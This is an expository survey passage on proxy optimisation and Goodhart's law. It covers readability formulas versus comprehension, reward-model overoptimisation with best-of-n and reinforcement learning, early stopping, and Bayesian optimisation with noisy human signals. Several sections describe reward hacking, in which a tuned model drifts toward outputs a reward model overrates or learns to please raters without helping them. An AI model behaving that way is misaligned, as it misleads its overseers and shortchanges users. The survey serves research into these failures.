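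They then randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the original, the simplified version or both, and asked them multiple-choice questions with five options. Participants answered 44.3% of questions correctly with the original and 48.2% with the simplified version. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles and between 3.5 and 5.5 points for law, finance, and aerospace and computing. It was just as large when participants could look back at the text as when they could not. In the Navy experiments, by contrast, simplification had made a practical difference only when recruits relied on memory.

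The average gain is close to the 3.3 points that simpler vocabulary produced in the first Navy experiment. Duffy and U'Ren dismissed that gain as having only minor practical significance, while Guidroz and colleagues treat theirs as a clear success. The two teams differ mainly on how large an effect has to be to matter. For a website with millions of readers, 4 points may be well worth having if the rewriting costs almost nothing.

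The biomedical examples suggest why those texts improved most. In a passage on lung disease, the model explained fibrosis as scarring and emphysema as damage to the air sacs, and correct answers to one question rose by 38 points. Such explanations give readers knowledge they lack, but they also lengthen sentences, which lowers the Flesch score unless other changes make up for it.

In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) found that the Flesch score and comprehension improved together. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite five German medical documents for readers with the reading level of an 11- or 12-year-old, and checked that each rewrite kept all the medical content. The average Flesch score rose from 22.9 to 48.4. They then randomly assigned each of 576 patients without medical training to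 one version of one document. Among those who completed the questions, patients given a simplified version understood it better than patients given an original. For the report of an MRI scan, correct answers rose from 53.7% to 80.3%. The score would have correctly predicted that these rewrites would help. But the study had only five pairs of documents, and the score rose in all of them, so it can't show whether a larger rise in the score comes with a larger rise in comprehension.

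*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries of health research written by models and by people. Readers rated the two kinds about equally but understood the human ones better. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised summaries. Its 50 participants read three expert-written summaries, then questioned a chatbot about three other pieces of research and read summaries that a model had tailored to their questions. They understood the tailored summaries better, but this may be partly because they had already discussed the research with the chatbot. Practice could also have helped, since they always read the expert-written summaries first.

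Readability scores have predicted such results poorly. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, automated measures failed to reflect human judgements of the summaries. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (2025) likewise found that readability measures generally correlate poorly with people's judgements of simplified text. The formulas also disagree with one another. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) compared human and machine simplifications of biomedical texts. The Flesch-Kincaid formula put the human versions at grade 12.7, Mistral's at 11.8 and Qwen's at 11.5. The Dale-Chall formula, which uses a list of familiar words, put the human versions at 9.4 and both language models' versions above 12, so a developer's choice between a human writer and a model would depend on which formula they used.

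A direct test of the proxy would compare the change in score with the change in comprehension over many revised texts. Gruteke Klein, Shubi and colleagues came close to this with their 162 news paragraphs. For each paragraph, they measured how much shorter, more common and more predictable the words had become. These changes had a correlation of 0.16 with the gain in correct answers, so they accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the gains. The true link is probably stronger, because only about 30 people read each version of a paragraph and each answered a single question about it, which must have added noise. In the Navy experiments, by contrast, differences in grade level between the original passages accounted for a third to a half of the variation in recruits' scores.

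## When stronger optimisation starts to hurt

With twenty layouts, the fastest was always the best bet, but that result depended on the distributions being normal. With other distributions, a strong enough search can lead to overoptimisation, where the proxy keeps rising while the target falls. This can happen through the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, for example when a search for speed selects a layout that people only skim.

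### One rare output

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which a language model can answer a prompt in three ways. The target is the answer's quality, meaning the probability that it is acceptable. The proxy is a reward model's score, which is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature that human judges happened to reward, perhaps a confident tone.

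| Output | Starting probability | Quality | Spurious feature | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The correlation between proxy and quality is 0.88 among the model's original answers. Someone who read 30 of them would more likely than not see no examples of C, the one output that the reward model badly overrates.

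Developers usually tune a language model to raise its expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best solution multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(proxy / λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here λ, the *temperature*, is the weight of the penalty, so a lower temperature means more optimisation pressure. Gans works out the two ends of the process, and the same formula gives the steps between them:

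| Temperature | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected proxy | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | under 0.1% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, tuning mostly replaces B with A, because their proxy scores are far apart. C scores only 0.02 higher than A. At a temperature of 0.05, this difference multiplies C's probability relative to A's by only 1.5, but at 0.01 it multiplies it by 7.4, and at 0.002 by about 22,000. Expected quality peaks at a temperature of about 0.035. Below about 0.008, the tuned model is worse than the original, even though its proxy score keeps rising as the temperature falls.

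The same thing happens without retraining if the developers use *best-of-n* sampling, in which they draw *n* answers from the original model and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Expected quality rises to 0.84 with four draws, falls below its starting value at 19 and is down to 0.47 at 100. With 100 draws, C appears at least once in 87% of cases, and the developers then always keep it because it has the highest proxy score.

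### How the tails decide

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how, in the general case, the expected target changes as they raise a threshold and keep only the options whose proxy score exceeds it. An option can get an extreme score because it is extremely good or because its discrepancy is extremely large. The outcome therefore depends on the *tails* of the target and discrepancy distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rarer in each.

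Suppose the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1. To pass a threshold *m*, a perfect option needs a discrepancy of at least *m* − 1, and a worthless one needs at least *m*. If discrepancies follow a normal distribution, each extra step into the tail reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. The ratio of the perfect option's chance of passing to the worthless one's therefore grows without limit as *m* rises, and the options that pass end up close to perfect.

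With an exponential distribution, each extra step is equally hard. A perfect option is therefore more likely to pass than a worthless one by the same factor at every high threshold, so the expected target value levels off as the threshold rises.

If the discrepancy follows a power law, the chance that it exceeds *x* is proportional to 1/*x*ᵏ for some constant *k*. The perfect option is then (*m* / (*m* − 1))ᵏ times as likely as the worthless option to pass a threshold of *m*. With *k* = 2.5, it is 5.7 times as likely to pass a threshold of 2, but only 1.3 times as likely to pass a threshold of 11. At very high thresholds, almost all the options that pass do so because of their discrepancy, and they are no better than options picked at random.

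The next table applies this reasoning to three invented cases. The discrepancy has a standard deviation of 0.149 in each, so the correlation between proxy and target across all options is 0.89 in all three. In the power-law case, the discrepancy is at least 0.1 and exceeds *x* with probability (0.1 / *x*)^2.5.

| Options kept | Expected target, normal discrepancy | Expected target, exponential discrepancy | Expected target, power-law discrepancy |
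|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's 2025 definitions, the normal case is benign, because the target still approaches its maximum, and the exponential case is weak. The power-law case is also weak, because the target falls back only to the average of unselected options, not to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead classify the power-law case as strong, because extra selection does harm.

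If the target also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. The proxy becomes an excellent guide among the highest-scoring options when extremely good options are more common than extreme discrepancies. If they are less common, stronger selection eventually does harm, though it may have to be very strong first. In one illustration by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the harm appeared only when they selected about one option in four million.

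They also offer a rough rule for power-law discrepancies. If the correlation between proxy and target is ρ, selecting a smaller share of options than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99, this threshold is 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The threshold is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. For the power-law case in the table, it is about half of all options, but the target keeps improving until only about a tenth are left.

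### When the discrepancy depends on the target

These results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the target, so a bad option is no more likely than a good one to have an inflated score. This assumption fails for the reading app, where layouts that make people skim inflate reading speed and reduce comprehension.

If the discrepancy between the signal and the target is not independent of the target, optimising the signal can leave the target lower than where it started. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy has zero mean and the same variance at every level of the target, but extreme discrepancies are more common where the target is worse. Raising the threshold then drives the expected target down without limit. An analyst who checked only the discrepancy's mean and variance would miss the problem.

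Majka and El-Mhamdi work out two cases of dependence. In the first, target and discrepancy are jointly normal with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. For a high threshold *m*, the expected target is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the expected target is 0.67*m* if the target and discrepancy are independent, 0.62*m* if their covariance is 0.3, and 0.78*m* if it is −0.3. The target keeps rising in all three cases, as it always does when its variance is larger than the discrepancy's. For normal distributions, dependence therefore changes how much the target gains but not whether the law is benign.

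In their second case, the target is exponential and the discrepancy has a power-law tail, with large discrepancies concentrated where the target is low. The expected target now falls to zero, its minimum, which makes this a strong case under both papers' definitions. It falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter. If the tail's density shrinks as 1/*x*ᵇ, doubling a high threshold divides the expected target by about 4 when *b* is 3 and about 16 when *b* is 5. With a lighter tail, only options with an even lower target can produce discrepancies extreme enough to pass the threshold. The general advice to worry about heavy tails therefore doesn't apply to every kind of dependence.

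Dependence can arise when a system changes the people who use it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose users come to want more of whatever it has already shown them. The proxy is a forecast of user satisfaction that underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the correlation between proxy and target was 0.8. But the version with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the target, while the highest target score was 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it suggestive rather than compelling.

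### Reward models judged by a larger model

Developers would have to collect fresh human judgements at every level of optimisation to find where a real reward model's scores stop matching those judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this by replacing human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model. They used its labels to train proxy reward models, optimised language models against those proxies, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

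They used the *KL divergence* to measure how far optimisation had moved a language model from its original version. The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely an output has become, averaged over the new model's outputs. In the three-output example, it is about 0.6 at the best temperature and 3.9 when the model always produces C. For best-of-*n*, it is conventionally calculated as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for a thousand draws.

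With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-*n*: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Reinforcement learning here means training the language model step by step to earn a higher proxy score. The constants α and β were fitted separately for each method and changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. A larger α means more improvement, and a larger β means that the reward model's errors outweigh the improvement sooner. The peak is at *d* = α/2β for best-of-*n* and at log *d* = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning. If optimisation continues to twice the peak distance for best-of-*n*, or about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning, the whole gain is lost.

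Both the rise and the later fall in gold score took more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-*n*, so a KL limit found for one method doesn't transfer to the other. Larger language models started out better and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at a similar KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so in their setup the penalty offered no better trade-off than stopping sooner.

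The same problem appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that tune a language model directly on people's choices. It used GPT-4 to judge how often the tuned model's answers beat human-written ones. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for a preference for long answers did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

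### How far the data allow a search to go

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more pressure, but the 2022 study found no clean rule for how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With *C* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, no method can improve the expected reward by more than

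σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pC)})

where *p* is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, *K*, reflects how much a search can choose. The best of *n* normal draws is about σ√(2 log *n*) above average, and picking it costs a KL divergence of roughly log *n*. The second limit reflects what the data can reveal. *C* comparisons involve at most 2*C* different responses, so even a perfect analyst could do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones among those.

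Developers should therefore increase the KL budget in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, *C*. For best-of-*n*, twice as many comparisons justify at most about twice as many draws. The reward grows much more slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log *C*) by only about 40%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-*n* reached at any *n*. For the smallest proxy, √(log *C*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √*C* and 57.1% for *C* itself. But log *C* without the square root explained 99.0%, which was too close to tell the two apart. For the larger proxies, the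 square root fitted better when the labels had no noise. The results are strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

The new rule also doesn't explain why the gold scores in 2022 went on to fall. Its upper bound only levels off once the budget exceeds what the data support. The bound doesn't describe the mistakes a particular reward model makes about responses unlike those in its data, and these determine whether the target falls and how fast.

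### Stopping before the target falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the fall geometrically and derive a rule for stopping optimisation before it begins. They study systems that repeatedly choose actions, where the numbers of states and actions are finite. The total reward is then a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each state, and only some combinations of these frequencies are possible.

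Suppose a tutoring program can offer up to 1 unit of explanation (*x*) and 2 units of jokes (*y*). Students' learning, the target, is *x* − 0.3*y*, and their rating, the proxy, is *x* + 0.5*y*. Starting from zero, the fastest way to raise the rating is to add half a unit of jokes for every unit of explanation. At *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.5, the rating is 1.25 and learning is 0.85. Explanation is now at its limit, so the program can raise the rating further only by adding jokes. At 2 units of jokes, the rating is 2 and learning has dropped to 0.4.

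Raising the proxy also raised the target until the search hit a boundary and had to change direction. After each such change, the proxy rises more slowly. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop the search when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain, where θ is an upper bound on the angle between proxy and target. In the tutoring example, the angle is about 43 degrees and the steepest gain is 1.12, so the search should stop once the gain falls below 0.77. Adding only jokes gains 0.5, so the program stops at the boundary, where learning is highest.

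The guarantee depends on the bound. If the makers had assumed an angle of at most 20 degrees, the cutoff would have been 0.38 and the program would have kept adding jokes. A bound that is too loose is safe but can miss improvements. If jokes had helped learning a little, the rule with 43 degrees would still have stopped at the same point.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the method in grid mazes, branching trees and randomly generated environments, with many pairs of proxy and true rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Stopping early prevented all of these falls but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Since about four in five experiments had no fall to prevent, the rule makes most sense where a fall would be very harmful. The rule also requires developers to estimate the angle, for example by having experts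 assess the true reward in a sample of cases.

### Limited and capable optimisers

In these examples, moderate optimisation helps, but strong optimisation can harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* for an AI system that pursues a fixed proxy based only on outcomes. Their capable optimiser knows exactly how its environment works and picks the plan with the highest expected proxy score. They compare it with an uninformed policy, such as an untrained network controlling a robot. The robot probably falls over and does little good or harm.

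Suppose the world could be in any of a million situations, each allowing a different set of outcomes. The optimiser will find the available outcome with the highest proxy score. To get acceptable results in most situations, the proxy must rank an acceptable outcome highest in each of those situations, so the designer has to supply information about many outcomes. The theorem gives a lower bound on how much information is needed. This bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, and the second is 1 divided by the probability that the most attainable outcome can be achieved.

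The bound can be large or small. If a typical outcome has a value close to 0.001, the acceptable minimum is 0.5 and the attainability is one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a developer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the requirement is prohibitive because they expect that specifying a single safe outcome could take terabytes and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of them. The theorem doesn't establish either estimate.

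The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. But people tend to value similar outcomes similarly, and reward models are useful because they generalise. An extension allows groups of outcomes to share one value, but it still assumes that the groups' values are independent. The result applies only to fixed proxies, and the paper suggests updating the proxy from new feedback as a possible remedy.

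A companion theorem concerns limited optimisers. Some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will do better than the uninformed policy, however little information the designer can supply, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in value. The theorem doesn't show whether a particular reward model is such a proxy, or how much pressure developers should apply.

### From model judges to human raters

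The reward-model experiments defined the target as the gold model's score. They therefore show how far a reward model departs from its raters' choices, but not how well those choices match what is good for people. If raters reward something harmful, or a language model learns to please them without helping them, the gold score can keep rising after the benefit to people has begun to fall.

Human mistakes also differ from the simulated ones. Aouad and colleagues randomly changed a third of the labels, and the square-root rule still fitted fairly well, explaining about 95% to 96% of the variation. But they drew each error separately, so they tested noise and not a bias, such as a preference for confident answers that most raters share. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

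In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and call for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI. The early-stopping theorem is a partial exception, because a reliable bound on the angle is enough to stop in time. However, no one has established such a bound for human ratings of language models.

Researchers also still need to measure how common heavy tails are in real applications, as Majka and El-Mhamdi note. Small samples can't settle this because the normal and power-law cases in the table of three discrepancies differ by only 0.01 among the top 10% of options, but by 0.41 among the top 0.01%. To get ten options from the top 0.01%, a developer would need to score 100,000 outputs with the proxy and then reliably measure the target for the top ten.

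## What Bayesian optimisation does with a noisy or biased signal

Bayesian optimisation is a search method for problems in which each test is slow or expensive. It suits tests on human readers, who can't read a page in 100,000 layouts the way a reward model can score 100,000 outputs. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, puts the usual limits at about 20 adjustable settings and a few hundred tests. The number of tests is small partly because human subjects will answer only so many questions. With so few measurements, an error in any of them can change what the search tests next.

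### One slider, three tests

Suppose the reading app has a single slider, *x*, which runs from 0 for the shortest lines to 1 for the longest. In this invented example, the proxy (speed) and the target (comprehension) are on a common scale where the best possible score is 1:

- proxy: M(x) = 1 − 4(x − 0.8)²
- target: G(x) = 1 − 4(x − 0.4)²

The makers know neither curve and measure only the proxy, which is highest at 0.8. Comprehension is highest at 0.4.

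The search starts from a Gaussian process, a model that gives every slider position a normal distribution of possible scores. Before any tests, let each distribution have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A formula known as the *kernel* sets the correlation between the scores at any two positions, here

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 0.18)

Positions 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.95 and positions 0.4 apart have a correlation of 0.41, so a test at one position also gives information about its neighbours.

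After each measurement, the software calculates a new prediction μ(x) and a new uncertainty σ(x) for every position:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

The vector *y* lists the measured scores, k(x) lists the correlations between *x* and each tested position, and K contains the correlations among the tested positions. I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance the makers assume. After a single test, the prediction at the tested position is y / (1 + λ), which is the shrinkage formula again. The measured scores don't appear in the second formula, so a surprising result doesn't increase the model's uncertainty.

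An acquisition function then chooses the next test. The *upper confidence bound* rule picks the position with the highest value of

μ(x) + βσ(x)

where a larger β makes the search explore more. Let β be 2 and λ be 0.04, and suppose the first two tests, at 0.2 and 0.6, happen to contain no noise. They measure −0.44 and 0.84, which gives:

| Slider position | Prediction | Uncertainty | Upper confidence bound |
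|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.98 |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 2.26 |

The prediction is higher at 0.8, but the rule picks 1.0 because the prediction there is so uncertain. The test at 1.0 measures 0.84, and the upper bound is then highest at a position of about 0.8. If the makers stop here and choose the position with the highest prediction, they will set the slider to 0.79.

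### Noise and the final recommendation

The makers could instead have adopted the position with the highest measured score, but when measurements are noisy, the highest score tends to overstate the true value, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose true speeds vary between layouts with a standard deviation of 10 words per minute, and the noise in each test has the same standard deviation. One layout, tested once, measures 12 words per minute above average. Another, tested four times, measures 7, 8, 10 and 11 above, an average of 9. If the two layouts are too different to be correlated, the model shrinks the first layout's lead to 6 and the second's to 7.2, because averaging four tests reduces the noise. The second layout is therefore the better choice.

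Garnett (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization*, calls the highest noisy score a "nonsensical" measure of a search's success. By that measure, very noisy data with one high outlier would rank above precise data that show real progress. The highest score is a reasonable approximation only when the noise is small.

Garnett recommends judging options by their predictions and distinguishes between choosing from all positions and choosing only from tested ones. In the slider example, the makers would choose position 0.79 if they considered all positions. If they considered only tested ones, they would choose position 1.0, whose prediction of 0.82 narrowly beats the 0.80 at position 0.6. Choosing an untested position relies more heavily on the model, which might be wrong.

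Noise also complicates the search. A popular acquisition function, *expected improvement*, calculates how much a new option would beat the best one so far, on average. When measurements are noisy, the true value of that best option is uncertain. Zhou, Ma and Blaschko (2023), in *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations*, note that some methods use the highest measured score, which can vary a lot by chance, while others use the best prediction but treat it as certain. Treating it as certain can keep the search close to the current best. Their corrected formula includes the uncertainty of the best option and its correlation with the new one.

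All these calculations depend on λ. Suppose the makers of the app assume noise of 1 word per minute when it is really 10. The predictions for the two layouts become 11.9 and 9.0, so the lucky layout now ranks first. The model also estimates the uncertainty of the layout tested once as about 1 word per minute instead of about 7. A good layout with one unlucky result would then have an upper bound only 2 words per minute above that result, and the search might never test it again.

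*Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) gives a formula for how large β must be for the confidence bounds to hold. Its main term is proportional to the true standard deviation of the noise divided by √λ. If that standard deviation is ten times what the makers assumed, the term must be at least ten times as large.

In simulations in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020), a standard confidence-bound search with a wrong prior was overconfident and failed to find the best option. A more cautious method worked despite the wrong prior but began to fail when the noise was larger than assumed.

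Frazier notes that almost all work on Bayesian optimisation assumes that noise is normally distributed, independent between tests and equally large for every option. According to *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction* (2024), the search can perform worse when the noise has another shape or varies between options. Human measurements are likely to break the usual assumptions. For example, a reader who answers the phone halfway through a page will produce an extreme reading time. *Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization* (2022) describes models that allow for such outliers by combining a narrow normal distribution for ordinary measurements with a wide one for extreme ones.

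### A precise search for the wrong thing

The search found slider position 0.79, where the proxy is within 0.001 of its maximum but comprehension, the target, is only 0.39. Positions chosen at random would average about 0.63 for comprehension. Further tests would move the recommendation to 0.8, where comprehension is 0.36. Regret, the shortfall from the best option, is then zero when measured by the proxy and 0.64 when measured by comprehension.

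The error comes from the signal the makers measured, not from the algorithm. If they had measured comprehension at the same three positions, the same calculation would have recommended 0.41, where comprehension is almost perfect.

Better sampling only makes the wrong answer more certain. Take just the two positions 0.4 and 0.8, and let each measurement of the proxy have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The makers test both positions equally often and keep the one with the higher average:

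| Tests per position | Chance of choosing 0.8 | Expected target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.38 |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 0.36 |

With fewer tests, noise sometimes leads the makers to the better layout by accident.

Records of old layouts might not have revealed the problem. The correlation between proxy and target is −0.25 over the whole slider, but 0.99 among layouts with short lines (settings from 0 to 0.4). The Gaussian process's uncertainty doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is about the proxy scores of untested layouts, not the difference between proxy and target.

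### How much a bounded discrepancy can cost

The makers can limit the damage if they know that proxy and target never differ by more than some amount *e*. Call the best option for the target *g* and the best option for the proxy *p*. Then

G(g) − G(p) = [G(g) − M(g)] + [M(g) − M(p)] + [M(p) − G(p)] ≤ e + 0 + e = 2e

The first and last brackets are differences between target and proxy for a single option, so neither can exceed *e*. The middle bracket can't be positive because no option has a higher proxy score than *p*. The proxy's best option therefore scores at most 2*e* below the best possible target score. If the search stops at an option whose proxy score is *r* below the maximum, the shortfall is at most 2*e* + *r*. More tests can reduce *r* but not 2*e*.

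No smaller limit holds in general, because the proxy can understate *g* by *e* and overstate *p* by *e*, so that the two have equal proxy scores even though *p* is worse by 2*e*.

On the slider, the discrepancy M − G is 3.2x − 1.92, which runs from −1.92 to 1.28. Adding 0.32 to every proxy score would centre this range on zero without changing which position wins, so the smallest usable *e* is 1.6 and the limit is 3.2. But the target varies by only 1.44 over the whole slider, so this limit is useless. The makers could tighten it by searching a narrower range, but they might exclude the best position.

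Establishing *e* is also hard, because the bound has to hold for every option the search could choose, including options unlike any in the old records.

### Regret bounds for misspecified models

Theorists have studied a related problem, in which the Gaussian process can't describe the measured function exactly. For example, reading speed might drop suddenly when a line becomes too wide for the screen, while the kernel assumes smooth changes. Bogunovic and Krause suppose that some function of the assumed smoothness stays within ε of the real one everywhere. They then add up the regret over *T* tests. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their upper bound on the total is

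γ√T + εT√γ

where γ is the *maximum information gain*, the most that *T* tests could reveal about the function under the model. For the kernel in the slider example, γ grows only as a power of log *T*. Dividing by *T* gives the average regret per test, γ/√T + ε√γ. The first term shrinks as the tests accumulate, but the second doesn't.

They reach this bound by adding ε√t/√λ to β after *t* tests. Without this addition, the confidence bounds would shrink too far, because repeated tests reduce the effect of noise but not of a constant error. This method requires knowing ε, but a second algorithm achieves nearly the same bound without knowing it. The second algorithm works in rounds that double in length. It always tests the option whose value is most uncertain, and at the end of each round it discards options that look clearly worse. It may discard the best option, but with high probability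 a nearly optimal one always remains.

Some loss proportional to εT is unavoidable over T tests. Suppose two options have identical measurements, but one is really ε better than it measures and the other is ε worse. The data are the same whichever option is better, so any algorithm that does well in one case does badly in the other. In at least one case, it loses an average of ε or more per test.

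Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, remove the factor √γ from the error term. Writing *n* for the number of tests, their bound is

√(γn) + nε

again ignoring constants and logarithms. If γ were 25 and ε 0.02, the error term per test would fall from 0.1 to 0.02. Their algorithm divides the range of options into smaller regions as tests accumulate and fits a separate model to each, so that an error in one region doesn't distort predictions in the others. The result requires extra conditions on the kernel, which the widely used Matérn kernels satisfy. Without such conditions, the older bound can't be improved in general.

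Both papers mainly measure regret on the function the algorithm observes, so ε reflects error in the model, not in the choice of proxy. A Gaussian process can fit the slider's proxy curve almost perfectly, which makes ε close to zero and the guarantee strong, but the search still settles on a layout that falls 0.64 short on the target.

Bogunovic and Krause also describe a version that fits a faulty proxy, in which the smooth function is the goal and each option's measurement contains a fixed error of up to ε. Regret measured on the smooth function differs from regret measured on the proxy by at most 2εT, the 2*e* bound summed over *T* tests. The guarantee then covers the goal, provided that the goal is smooth enough and differs little from the proxy everywhere. The makers can't determine from the mathematics alone whether these conditions hold for reading speed.

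### Learning from pairwise choices

Bayesian optimisation can also work from pairwise choices instead of scores. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, assume that every option has a hidden utility *f*, and that a person prefers *x* to *x′* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(f(x) − f(x′))))

If *f* were the slider's proxy curve, people would prefer 0.8 to 0.4 in about 65% of comparisons.

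The algorithm splits its comparisons into rounds, so a budget of 100 gives rounds of 10, 32, 57 and 1. Within each round, it repeatedly shows people the pair with the most uncertain outcome. At the end of the round, it discards any option that is very likely to lose more than half its comparisons with some other remaining option. Answers given during a round don't affect which pairs people see in that round, which allows narrower confidence intervals.

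The total regret over *T* comparisons is at most about √(γT), where γ is again the maximum information gain. This is the same order as the best bounds for numerical scores. An earlier bound also contained the square of a constant that can exceed 22,000 when utilities range from −5 to 5. The constant is so large because when one option wins almost every time, the answers hardly show how much better it is. The new algorithm avoids this by gradually removing weak options, so that later comparisons are close.

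Kayal and colleagues tested the method on 275 restaurants from the review site Yelp, using people's ratings as the hidden utilities. The method had lower average regret than a leading alternative.

This regret measures how often people would prefer the best option to the ones the algorithm showed them, so it depends on the preferences they express, not on the target. If they choose layouts according to the slider's proxy curve, a setting of 0.8 has zero regret, while the layout they would understand best counts as a mistake. Choosing questions efficiently can't correct this, because every answer reflects the same preferences.

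The model also assumes that all the answers reflect a single, stable utility. Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues (2020) discuss what happens when this assumption fails in *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization*. In their system, a person moves a slider to the best position instead of choosing between two options, which gives as much information as many comparisons. They tried it with people positioning a simulated molecule on a surface. But a question that changes many properties at once is harder to answer, and someone with no real preference may give an arbitrary answer instead of saying so.

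Mikkola and colleagues point out that a Gaussian process can handle arbitrary answers about a property by keeping its estimate of that property uncertain. This works if the answers are random. But if someone always leaves the slider in the middle when unsure, the model would learn a consistent but false preference.

### People change during the search

People learn and get tired over repeated tests, but most of the theory treats the measurements as if they came from an unchanging instrument. If practice makes a reader 1 word per minute faster with every test, whatever the layout, then a layout shown in the last 5 of 25 tests will measure 20 words per minute faster, on average, than an equally good one shown in the first 5. Bayesian optimisation makes this kind of error likely because it tests promising layouts more often later on. The usual noise model has no term for the order of the tests,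 so the practice gain looks like an advantage of the later layouts.

Fatigue has the opposite effect and makes later layouts look worse. *Active Learning of Fractional-Order Viscoelastic Model Parameters for Realistic Haptic Rendering* (2025) describes a search for the settings that made simulated materials feel most realistic through a touch device. The researchers gave each participant 25 trials to balance a thorough search against fatigue. That was enough for most participants to get close to the model's best region. Later trials also more often involved materials that felt alike, so participants probably had to make the finest distinctions when they were most tired.

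Ratings can also drift as people's standards change. A reader who has just seen several good layouts may give an average one a lower score than they would have at the start. Pairwise choices should be less sensitive to this because the reader judges both layouts by the same standard. Whatever the signal, the makers can retest one fixed layout every few tests. If its score changes, they can estimate the drift and correct the other scores.

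Practice and luck can also distort measurements of a search's success. *Continual Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2025) reports experiments that optimised typing speed and measured progress by each person's best speed so far, which can never fall. If an interface never changed and the noise had a standard deviation of 5 words per minute, the best of ten tests would be about 8 words per minute above the true speed, on average. When calculating regret, the researchers also treated each person's highest observed speed as the best they could achieve, which probably set the standard too high. Their comparison between two search methods is more reliable, because luck should inflate both methods' results about equally.

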